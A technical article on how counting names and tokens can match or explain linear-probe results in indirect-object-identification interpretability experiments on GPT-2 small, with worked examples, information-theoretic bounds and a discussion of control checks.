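# Surface-count shortcuts in name-based interpretability benchmarks

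## Name prompts and the classifiers trained on a model's activations

A surface-count shortcut sorts prompts into classes by counting things in their text, such as repeated names or tokens (the units of text a language model reads, usually words or pieces of words), without running the model under study. Such shortcuts matter in interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model computes between the prompt and the answer. In a common experiment, researchers fill a few sentence patterns with first names, run the model on the resulting prompts, and record its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. They then train a classifier to tell one class of prompt from another using only the activations. If the classifier succeeds, they may conclude that the model represents whatever distinguishes the classes. That conclusion is weak when a count taken from the text would have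 sorted the prompts just as well.

### The task and its templates

The best-known prompts of this kind come from indirect object identification (IOI), a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced to study GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. One prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", leaving the model to supply the next word. The answer is Mary, the indirect object, who receives the drink. Her name occurs once in the prompt, while the name of the subject, John, occurs twice. Papers on the task write IO for the indirect object and S1 and S2 for the two mentions of the subject.

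The same sentence can introduce its two people in either order, and it can also take a third name in place of the repeated one:

| Version | Prompt | Name to predict |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| BABA | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| ABC | When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | none |

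In the first two labels, A stands for the indirect object and B for the subject, and the last letter is the answer. An ABC prompt has no single right answer. It keeps the grammar of an IOI prompt but removes the repetition the task depends on, which makes it a useful neutral reference. Wang and colleagues switched off parts of GPT-2 small by replacing the activations of those parts with averages over ABC prompts. Averages over IOI prompts would not have worked, because every IOI prompt repeats a name and the average would have preserved information about that repetition.

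Wang and colleagues made ABC prompts by drawing three new names. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) keeps the first two names from the IOI prompt and changes only the third, so the two prompts differ in exactly one word.

All of these prompts come from templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for names, places and objects. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, each in both name orders, with 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for the places and objects. Every word that went into a slot was one token long, and much of the method depends on that choice. GPT-2 small splits the example prompt into fourteen tokens, with the second "John" at position ten. If the names, place and drink are replaced with other one-token words, the second mention of the subject is still at position ten, so an experimenter can average the activations there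 over hundreds of prompts. A two-token name would shift every later token by one position.

The alignment is limited because a given position plays different grammatical roles in different templates. Wang and colleagues therefore computed their averages separately for each template. Position two holds the indirect object in the ABBA example and the subject in the BABA example, so *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) splits the IOI data into two datasets.

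One-token names also make the answer easy to score. A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a logit, a number that rises with the probability that the token comes next. The score is the logit of the indirect object's name minus the logit of the subject's name, so it is positive when the right name has the higher logit. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time across 100,000 prompts.

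Templates also let researchers pair prompts. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, replace an internal activation with the corresponding one from a partner prompt, and measure how much the answer changes. The corresponding activation is clearly defined only if the two prompts line up. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (November 2026) still uses paired ABBA and BABA templates for its IOI experiments on GPT-2 small.

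The datasets have grown since 2022. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) generated the IOI prompts for *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from 43 templates, 166 first names, 247 places and 319 objects. They describe four splits of 10,000 prompts each, although their table of dataset sizes gives only 1,000 for each of the two test splits. They checked that every name is a single token for all the models they tested, including GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with eight altered versions. One, an ABC prompt, changes only the third name; the others swap the roles or positions of the two people, replace their names, or combine these changes.

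### The 2022 algorithm

Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 that GPT-2 small completes these prompts in three steps:

1. Find all the names in the prompt (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They traced the steps to 26 attention heads, the units of a transformer that move information from one token position to another. Duplicate token heads, previous token heads and induction heads together detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads then turn attention away from the subject, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Backup name movers take over if the regular ones fail, while negative name movers make the answer less likely. They studied one small model on one family of sentences, so the account may not hold on other prompts.

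A short script could carry out the same three steps on the prompt text. The right answer to an IOI prompt depends, by construction, on how often each name occurs, and nothing about stores or drinks enters into it. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, took this to its end and removed the English altogether. The training data were sequences of two different names followed by a repeat of one of them. With six names there are 30 ways to choose an ordered pair and two ways to repeat, so 60 sequences in total. A one-layer transformer with a single attention head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads it got every sequence right. (Adhikari labels the two orders BABA and BAAB; the second is ABBA with the letters exchanged.)

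### What the classifier reads and how researchers score it

Classifiers on name prompts usually read the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small, this vector is 768 numbers long. It starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position in the prompt. If a layer receives x and computes y from it, the next layer receives x + y. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory.

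Experimenters often record the residual stream at the last token, where the model has to produce the name. GPT-2 small adds a position vector to the stream before the first layer, and the last token's position gives the length of the prompt. If one class of prompts is longer than the other, a classifier trained on the stream can use length to tell them apart, even at the input to the first layer.

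A raw activation is hard to interpret because its 768 numbers mix many things together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a combination of learned directions, called features, with only a few active at once. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used a published SAE that turns the 768 numbers into 24,576 features, nearly all at or near zero on any one prompt. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on IOI prompts with 16 names and obtained features that each respond to one particular name, far more strongly when it is the indirect object than when it is the subject. A classifier can take either the raw activation or the SAE features as its input.

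The usual classifier is a linear probe. Write h for the activation vector. The probe holds one weight for each number in h, together forming a vector w, and a constant b, and it computes

score = w·h + b

where w·h means that each number in h is multiplied by its weight and the products summed. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) passes this score through a logistic function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 so that it can serve as a probability. Training adjusts w and b until prompts of one class score high and prompts of the other score low. The language model itself does not change.

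Researchers have to score a probe on prompts that were not in its training set, because a linear probe with 768 weights and 300 training prompts can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned by coin toss. A good score on new prompts shows that the activation contains information about the label, but not that the model uses that information, a limit of all probing that Sawant and Krejčí point out.

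Accuracy, the share of prompts that the classifier labels correctly, is the simplest measure. A classifier that guesses at random scores about 50% when the two classes are equally large. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) points out that accuracy is misleading when the classes are unequal. For example, GPT-2 small answered 239 of Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 300 prompts correctly, so a classifier that always predicts success is right 79.7% of the time. Accuracy also depends on a threshold, the score above which the classifier predicts yes. If the threshold is badly placed, accuracy can be low even when the classifier ranks the prompts well.

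AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems. Take every possible pair of one positive and one negative prompt. Then

AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

AUROC is the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a value below 0.5 means the score separates the classes in the opposite direction from the expected one. The always-yes classifier from the last paragraph gets 0.5 because it gives every prompt the same score, and so does a count that is the same on every prompt. Ties are common with counts, which have only a few possible values, whereas a probe almost never gives two prompts exactly the same score.

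### Three questions for a classifier

Experiments on name prompts use classifiers trained on a model's activations to answer at least three different questions, and counts taken from the text matter differently for each.

One probe classifies prompts as IOI or ABC, a label determined by the text. An IOI prompt contains two distinct names and an ABC prompt contains three, so counting distinct names is enough to tell them apart. A probe that classifies them correctly may have found a representation of the indirect object, or only a trace of the repeated name.

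Another task is to identify the order of the names, ABBA or BABA. The ABBA and BABA examples above contain exactly the same words, so they have the same number of tokens, names, distinct names and repeats. In a set of matched pairs like this one, counts therefore carry no information about order. In an unmatched set they could help only by accident, for instance if longer templates happened to supply more of the BABA prompts. Any rule that uses the sequence of names can still get the answer from the text by checking whether the third name matches the first or the second.

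Some models also process prompts differently depending on name order. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced which components and signals drove attention on individual IOI prompts, using two name orders and 15 wordings, and grouped the prompts by the similarity of their traces. For GPT-2 small, the prompts fell cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear subdivision by wording. For Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they fell into a larger number of small groups that followed the wording. A probe for name order in GPT-2 small therefore targets a difference that affects the model's processing. The probe's score alone could not show this, because the order is already plain from the text.

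The remaining task is to predict whether the model will answer correctly, a label that depends on the model's output and can't be assigned from the text alone. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this on GPT-2 small. A linear classifier predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.929 from the raw residual stream at the input to layer 8, averaged over the last three tokens, and 0.927 from the 100 SAE features that differed most between failures and successes. Name counts would score 0.5, because every prompt in their set has three name mentions and two distinct names. Other properties of the wording can still help predict failure. In this set the object in the prompt did, since 42 of the 61 failures came from the 45 prompts in which it was "the keys".

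The answer to this last question also depends on how the experimenter scores the model. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let GPT-2 small generate text freely and counted an answer as correct only if the first word was the right name. Mueller and colleagues scored the same model both ways on the MIB prompts. It got 92% right when it generated freely and 100% when they compared only the candidate names. Under the second rule, the model makes no errors, so there are no examples of failure for training a classifier to predict it.

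## How counting names and tokens can classify prompts perfectly

Whether a prompt is IOI or ABC depends only on its text, so anyone with the templates can calculate how well a counting rule will tell the two apart without running a model.

### The count vector

For a prompt x, let

s(x) = (tokens, name tokens, distinct names, largest number of repeats)

The first entry of s(x) is the length of the prompt in tokens, the second is the number of those tokens that belong to names, and the third is the number of different names. The fourth is the number of times the most frequent name occurs, so it equals 1 when no name repeats. A surface-count classifier takes only s(x), or part of it, as input.

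The standard example has 14 tokens in GPT-2 small, including one for the comma. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that many interpretability researchers use, prints the tokens of a sentence with the same shape and lists 15, because the library puts a start token in front. Either convention works if it is the same for every prompt. Without the start token, the counts are:

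| Prompt | Tokens | Name tokens | Distinct names | Largest repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | 14 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Paul gave a drink to | 14 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The two prompts have the same length and the same number of name tokens, but they differ in the last two entries. Every other pair of this kind differs in the same entries, because an IOI prompt always has one name twice and another once, while an ABC prompt has three names once each. The rules "IOI if there are fewer than 2.5 distinct names" and "IOI if some name occurs more than 1.5 times" therefore both classify every prompt correctly. Used as scores, the largest repeat count and the negated number of distinct names each have an AUROC of 1.

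The count that separates the classes depends on the templates. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses prompts that introduce three friends, two of whom then give something to the third. With one-token names, such a prompt has five name tokens, three distinct names and a largest repeat of 2. If a researcher mixed these prompts with two-person IOI and ABC prompts, the threshold of 2.5 distinct names would mislabel every three-person prompt as ABC, but the largest repeat would still separate the classes perfectly.

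### The condition for perfect accuracy

A surface-count classifier can reach perfect accuracy exactly when no value of s occurs in both classes. The classifier must give the same label to any two prompts with the same s, so if a value occurs in both classes, it gets some of those prompts wrong. If no value does, a lookup table from values to labels gets every prompt right.

When the values overlap, the best possible accuracy follows from how much they overlap. Take two equally common classes, and let p(v) and q(v) be the shares of the first and second class with s = v. The best rule picks the more common class for each value, so

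best accuracy = ½ × the sum over all v of max(p(v), q(v))

This is 100% if the classes share no value and 50% if the counts have the same distribution in both.

Suppose an experimenter fills the three slots of an ABC prompt by drawing each name independently from a list of 100, the length of the list that Wang and colleagues used, and doesn't check for duplicates. About 3% of the intended ABC prompts then contain one name twice and have the same s as an IOI prompt, so the formula gives a best accuracy of 98.5%. Mueller and colleagues avoid this flaw in MIB by requiring that the third name not appear in the first clause, so counts can classify their IOI and ABC prompts with 100% accuracy.

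The condition has to hold for all the prompts that the templates can generate, not just a sample. In a sample of a few hundred long and varied texts, almost every text may have its own value of s, so a lookup table would fit the sample perfectly but fail on new texts. Classifying with a single threshold also requires every value in one class to lie above every value in the other, which the condition doesn't guarantee. If IOI prompts were 14 or 18 tokens long and ABC prompts were 16, identifying the class perfectly from length would take two thresholds.

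### When only the length differs

Token counts can reveal a prompt's label even when names repeat in the same way across labels. One of the templates that Wang and colleagues used is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". Another is five words longer because it replaces "went" with "were thinking about going" and "gave" with "wanted to give", but is otherwise the same.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the difference between giving something and only wanting to give it, and uses one of these templates for each class. With one-token words in the slots, every prompt has s = (15, 3, 2, 2) in the first class and s = (20, 3, 2, 2) in the second. Any length threshold between 15 and 20 classifies them perfectly. The words in the slots can also separate the classes by length. In TransformerLens' tutorial, a prompt in which John gives "the bag"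 has 15 tokens and one in which he gives "a bottle of milk" has 17.

Names are harder to control, because the number of tokens in a name depends on the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) note that Emily can be a single token where Emilee is two. They ran 497,583 first names through the tokenizers of 12 models. Only 4,052 of the names were a single token in all 12, while 23,095 were a single token in at least one. Prompts that all have the same length in one model can therefore differ in length in another.

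A name's token count can also depend on its capitalization and on the space before it, which many tokenizers attach to the word. For the GPT-4 tokenizer, Nayeem and Rafiei counted 8,685 names that were a single token in at least one of eight combinations of casing and leading space. Only 5,051 were a single token in the form names usually take inside a sentence, capitalized and with a space before them.

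Using different kinds of names in the two classes can accidentally create a length cue. Among 7,469 fairly common names, Nayeem and Rafiei found that 49.8% of those associated with men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of those associated with women. The single-token rate was higher for the men's names in all 12 tokenizers. If a researcher trains a probe to tell prompts about men from prompts about women without selecting names by token count, the prompts about women will tend to be longer.

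A length cue can also arise when both classes use the same template and the same list of names. Suppose half the names on the list are one token long and half are two, and return to the IOI and ABC versions of the sentence about the store. In an IOI prompt the subject's name occurs twice, so a long name there adds two tokens, while in an ABC prompt each name adds at most one. The lengths then have these distributions:

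| Class | 14 tokens | 15 tokens | 16 tokens | 17 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| ABC | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The average length is 15.5 tokens in both classes, and the AUROC of length is exactly 0.5 because both distributions are symmetric around that average. Length still helps predict the class, since a rule that labels the shortest and longest prompts IOI and the rest ABC is right 62.5% of the time. A researcher who compared only average lengths or AUROCs would miss this pattern.

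Long names can also hide a cue. The template "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to" is one token shorter than the first of the two "Then" templates above. If each class uses one of these two templates and all names are one token long, length separates the classes perfectly, with 14 tokens in one and 15 in the other. With the mixed list of names, the lengths run from 14 to 17 in one class and from 15 to 18 in the other, and the best accuracy from length alone drops to 62.5%. But a linear rule on the first two entries of the count vector s still classifies every prompt correctly, because the total minus the name tokens is always 11 in one class and 12 in the other.

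### Name order

Counts cannot distinguish the ABBA prompt from the BABA prompt in a matched pair. Both versions of the sentence about the store have s = (14, 3, 2, 2), so any rule based on s gives them the same label. Over a set of such pairs, accuracy and AUROC are exactly 50% and 0.5.

Counting particular words does not help either, because the two prompts contain the same words. *Feature extraction*, a page in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives a similar example with "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?", which have identical word counts. It suggests also counting pairs of adjacent words, since "is this" occurs only in the question.

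Adjacent pairs are not enough for name order. Two names can fill the sentence about the store in four ways, written here as the sequence of names:

| Order | Prompts |
|---|---|
| ABBA | Mary, John, John; and John, Mary, Mary |
| BABA | John, Mary, John; and Mary, John, Mary |

No two names are next to each other in the sentence, so each pair of adjacent words contains at most one name. A linear rule's score is therefore the sum of one term for each of the three name slots, which depends only on the name in that slot, and a constant for the rest of the sentence. In each row of the table, each name fills each slot exactly once. The two ABBA scores therefore have the same total as the two BABA scores, so no threshold can have both ABBA scores above it and both BABA scores below it.

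Longer phrases fail for the same reason until one is long enough to include both the second and third names, which takes six words in this sentence ("John went to the store John"). Determining the order requires comparing two names, and a linear rule on short phrases cannot compare them.

Word counts can still reveal the order if each pair of names always comes in the same sequence. The eight prompts in TransformerLens' tutorial put John before Mary, Tom before James, Dan before Sid and Martin before Amy, and each pair appears once with each person as the giver. All eight prompts have the same s, but a rule that adds 1 for each mention of Mary, James, Sid or Amy and subtracts 1 for each mention of the other four names scores +1 on every ABBA prompt and −1 on every BABA prompt. The rule would be useless on new names because it relies on these eight.

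The tutorial uses these prompts to trace GPT-2 small's computation, not to train a classifier, so the flaw is harmless there. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) also uses pairs that share a sentence, two names and all token positions, and differ only in which name repeats. Within each pair, s is constant but the counts of the individual names differ. Franco and colleagues balanced their IOI set across both orders and all templates, so length carries no information about order there.

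### Text baselines that miss the repeated name

Researchers who worry about shortcuts often train a text-only baseline on word counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies probes for unsafe prompts, describes the usual method. Each prompt becomes a list of counts, one for each word in the vocabulary, and a logistic regression learns one weight per word. This baseline is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, but it uses word counts instead of activations.

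On IOI and ABC prompts, a baseline of this kind can fail even though counting distinct names is perfect. Take one sentence and three names, A, B and C. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shortens ABBA to ABB, leaving off the answer because the prompt stops before it. In that notation, three of the possible IOI prompts are ABB, BCC and CAA. The name counts are:

| Prompt | A | B | C |
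|---|---|---|---|
| ABB | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| BCC | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| CAA | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All the other words are the same in every prompt. Averaging the word counts of ABB, BCC and CAA gives the word counts of ABC, so a linear rule on those counts gives ABC the average of the other three scores. If those three all score above the threshold, ABC does too. A linear rule meant to separate ABC from the other three therefore gets at least one of the four prompts wrong, whatever its weights and however much data it had. A longer list of names doesn't help, because it contains many such triples.

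The failure can be total by the usual measure. If w_A, w_B and w_C are the weights of the three names, then

score(ABB) − score(ABC) = (w_A + 2w_B) − (w_A + w_B + w_C) = w_B − w_C

The score of ACC differs from that of ABC by w_C − w_B, the same amount in the other direction. Every IOI prompt over the three names has a partner like this, so for each one that scores above ABC, another scores equally far below. If all the IOI prompts are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights. A researcher who got that result might conclude that the text does not reveal the label.

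Recording only whether each word is present, not how often, removes the problem. ABB then becomes (1, 1, 0) and ABC stays (1, 1, 1). A rule that gives every name a weight of −1 effectively counts distinct names. It scores −2 on all IOI prompts and −3 on all ABC prompts, so a threshold of −2.5 separates them.

It can count only the names it knows, however. scikit-learn's word counters ignore any word that was not in the training texts. An ABC prompt with two familiar names and one new one scores −2, and the rule labels it IOI. If all the names are new, an IOI prompt and the matching ABC prompt have identical word lists and get the same score. This would happen on MIB, where Mueller and colleagues kept the names in the training, validation and test splits separate. A count of distinct names does not depend on which names they are:

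| Text rule for IOI versus ABC | Names from the training set | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule on raw word counts | cannot be perfect | chance |
| Linear rule on word presence | can be perfect | chance |
| Threshold on distinct names | perfect | perfect |

("Chance" assumes that the two classes share the same sentences, so that only the names differ.)

The result about raw counts does not carry over to every word-count baseline, because many rescale the counts first. The most common rescaling, TF-IDF, gives more weight to rare words. scikit-learn's version also divides each prompt's vector of weighted counts by its length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). With the rare-word weighting switched off, and without the word "a", which scikit-learn skips by default, that length is √16 = 4 for the standard IOI example and √14 ≈ 3.74 for the ABC version with Paul. The word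 "gave" occurs once in each prompt, but its rescaled value is 0.25 in the IOI prompt and 0.267 in the ABC prompt. A linear rule could separate the two prompts from that word alone, because the repeated name makes the IOI vector longer and so shrinks every other entry.

Log-scaling has a similar effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline in which a word that occurs twice counts as 1 + ln 2 ≈ 1.69 before the other rescaling steps. The names in an IOI prompt then add up to 2.69 and those in an ABC prompt to 3, so a linear rule with equal weights can tell the prompts apart. Two baselines both called "word counts plus logistic regression" can therefore differ in whether they detect a repeated name, depending on their settings.

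Hand-made text features vary just as much. A second baseline in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses the number of characters, words, capitalized words, digits and commas, and a few similar features. These are sensible for that study's questions, but they are all identical for the sentence with John as the giver and the one with Paul.

*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models represent who wrote a text, has a baseline with 14 surface statistics. One is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio would detect the repeated name, since it is 11/13 ≈ 0.85 with John and 12/13 ≈ 0.92 with Paul, and it would work for names outside the training set.

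The type-token ratio is a weaker cue than the number of distinct names because other words repeat too. One of Wang and colleagues' templates opens with "When [B] and [A] got a [OBJECT] at the [PLACE]" and mentions the object again when [B] decides to give it away. The ABC version of this template has 14 different words out of 17, a ratio of about 0.82, which is lower than the 0.85 of the standard IOI example. No single threshold on the ratio therefore separates IOI from ABC in a set that mixes the two templates.

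### The task itself depends on a count

In many experiments, the shortcut is unrelated to what the researcher wants to study, as when prompt length indicates whether someone made a gift or only wanted to make one. In IOI, however, the name count defines the right answer. A surface-count classifier separates IOI from ABC by checking whether a name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues' proposed algorithm for GPT-2 small finds the repeated name and drops it. The shortcut and the proposed mechanism are nearly the same rule, so it is hard to tell what a probe that matches the count has detected.

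Counting is harder for a transformer than for a script. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. The TransformerLens tutorial points out that a head at the last token that puts a weight of 0.3 on each of two Johns gets the same result as one that puts 0.6 on a single John. The repetition is easier to detect at the second John, where a head only needs to find an earlier copy of the same token. This may be why the one-head model that Adhikari trained could not distinguish the correct name from the other one.

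The counting rule does not exactly match the mechanism, as prompts from outside the templates show. Wang and colleagues also describe the task with a grammatical rule, which is to predict the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The two rules always agree on IOI prompts. Wang and colleagues then tested GPT-2 small on passages that mention the correct name a second time. In one, John and Mary go to the store, a separate sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and John then hands over a bottle of milk. Both names occur twice, so the counting rule gives no answer, while the grammatical rule still gives Mary.

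GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of these passages, up from 0.7% on ordinary IOI prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, leaving the right name with only one mention, the rate was 0.4%. A second mention of the right name therefore makes errors more common, as the counting rule predicts, but the model still ranks the right name higher in about three-quarters of the passages where counting alone cannot identify it.

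## What it means when a count matches an activation classifier

Many probing results rest on the inference that a model represents a label Y if a probe can predict Y from the model's activations. This does not necessarily follow, because the model computes its activations from text that contains the counts, so the probe may be using the counts to predict Y.

### The argument in bits

Information theory makes the gap exact. Draw a prompt at random from the set. Let Y be its label, S its count vector and R the activation that the experimenter records. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the label, and for two equally common classes it is 1 bit. H(Y|S) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the counts. The mutual information I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R) is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces the uncertainty. For someone who already knows the counts,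 the reduction is

I(Y;R|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|R,S)

If the counts S determine the label Y, as they do for IOI and ABC prompts, then H(Y|S) = 0. I(Y;R|S), the information that the activations R add about the label once the counts are known, lies between 0 and H(Y|S), so it is also 0. A probe with 100% accuracy recovers one bit about the label, which the counts already supply. A larger model or a better layer would not change this, because the result follows from the prompts alone.

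The opposite case is a label that is independent of the counts. The information that R and S jointly carry about Y can be split in two ways:

I(Y;S) + I(Y;R|S) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;S|R)

When the label Y is independent of the surface counts S, I(Y;S) is zero. Since I(Y;S|R) cannot be negative, the chain rule then gives I(Y;R|S) ≥ I(Y;R), where R is the activations. Above-chance accuracy on such a set therefore cannot come from S alone. For example, if a probe classifies 90% of matched ABBA and BABA prompts correctly, its predictions carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the order (1 bit minus 0.47, the entropy of a 90/10 split), and the counts supply none of it. The probe may still rely on a text cue that S leaves out, such as the sequence of the names.

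Most sets fall in between. In the earlier example with one-token and two-token names, prompt length alone classified 62.5% of IOI and ABC prompts correctly, which amounts to about 0.05 bits. A perfect probe on that set would provide about 0.95 bits beyond length. Adding the number of distinct names to S reduces that remainder to zero, so the answer always depends on which cues the experimenter put into S.

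Suppose S included the whole text. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, so the vectors a language model computes contain no more of that information than the sentence does. The remainder would then be zero for any label that follows from the text, and no probe could ever show anything, which is a reason not to define S so broadly.

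*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) avoids this conclusion by measuring only the information that a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can use. It compares an encrypted document with its decrypted version. Both contain the same information about the topic, but a reader without the key can use little of it in the encrypted version. In this sense, a model's computation can create usable information. The objection about counts still applies, because a threshold on the number of distinct names is a linear rule on S. Once a linear probe has the counts, the activation adds no usable information about IOI versus ABC.

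### What a match leaves open

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts the same idea on the scale of the scores. The floor is the score that a declared set of simple inputs can reach, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom and rates a probe by the share of it that the probe recovers:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

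When the simple inputs are counts, telling matched ABBA and BABA prompts apart has a floor of 50% and a ceiling of 100%, so a probe with 90% accuracy recovers 0.8 of the headroom. For telling IOI and ABC prompts apart, the floor and ceiling are both 100%, so there is no headroom and the formula divides by zero.

If a probe does only as well as the counts on such a set, that does not show that the model lacks a mechanism for finding the indirect object, or that the probe uses the counts. Suppose that at the last token, one model records only that some name repeats, another records how many different people the prompt mentions, and a third records the right answer whenever there is one. A linear probe could separate IOI from ABC perfectly in all three, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

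Garg took a similar view of published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. A classifier on the conversation text did about as well as the probes. The role-played conversations were written to reveal those attributes, so Garg concluded that the probes' scores neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

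A match below the ceiling is even weaker evidence, because the two classifiers may be right about different prompts. Suppose the counts determine the label for 60 of 100 prompts and give no information about the other 40, while the activation determines it for those 40 and for 20 of the first 60. If each classifier guesses the rest and gets half of them right, both score 80%. A classifier using both scores 100%. The difference between the two accuracies is zero, even though adding the activation to the counts raises accuracy by 20 points.

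Hewitt and colleagues propose conditional probing to estimate what an activation adds to a baseline. The experimenter trains one probe on the baseline and the activation together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activation, then compares their scores. On RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, subtracting the baseline's score from the activation's score suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. With conditional probing, they found that only the part already available from the input embeddings fades.

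Two scores can also match because the test set is small. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), an activation probe beat a baseline built on the model's uncertainty by 0.033 in AUROC, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141. That interval includes both a useful gain and a loss. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore much weaker than the exact tie on IOI and ABC prompts, which holds for every prompt the templates can generate.

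### Shuffled labels

The most common check on a probe is to assign the labels at random and train it again. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so a perfect fit to the training data would have meant nothing. It therefore reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer on shuffled labels and required accuracy on the real labels to beat those runs. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that the check also detects leaks, because a pipeline that beats chance on random labels has one, usually in how it standardizes the data or divides it into training and test folds.

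Neither use has anything to do with counts. Shuffling leaves the prompts as they are, but about half the prompts with two distinct names now carry the label "IOI" and about half carry "ABC". The number of distinct names no longer predicts the label, so the counting rule fails along with the probe:

| Labels | Threshold on distinct names | Probe that relies on distinct names |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 100% |
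| Shuffled | about 50% | about 50% |

A probe that relied only on the count would pass a shuffled-label control with the best possible result. Something close to this happened in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of probes for ten emotions. The shuffled-label control scored 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance, but this didn't show how much of the probes' accuracy could be matched using words alone. A classifier on weighted word counts scored 54.6%, compared with 63.6% for the best probe.

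Shuffling labels in a way that preserves their link to a surface cue can expose the shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so position is a cue. One of the paper's controls preserves the link between position and label by shuffling labels only among states at the same position.

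For name prompts, the equivalent control shuffles labels only among prompts with the same S. Every such group of IOI and ABC prompts has a single label, so the shuffle changes nothing and the control probe scores as well as the real one, as it should. In the example with mixed name lengths, shuffling within each length leaves a cue that gives 62.5% accuracy, so a real probe would have to beat 62.5% instead of 50%.

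### Control tasks and held-out names

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the concern that a probe can do well by memorizing. A part-of-speech probe can do this by learning each word's usual label, whatever else the activations contain. Their control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can solve the task only by memorizing the labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

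A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network could memorize much more easily than the linear probe, a difference that was not visible in the part-of-speech scores alone.

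Control tasks are still in use, and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) includes one alongside a baseline on input embeddings. The design needs a change for name prompts, because the last token is always "to" and every prompt would get the same control label. An experimenter could instead assign a random label to each name and give each prompt the label of its giver. The threshold on distinct names would score 100% on the real task but only about 50% on this control, because a counting rule memorizes nothing. Its selectivity would therefore be about 50 points, the most one can expect with two balanced classes and a control at chance.

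The counting rule has high selectivity without using a representation, which is a problem for how selectivity is often interpreted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

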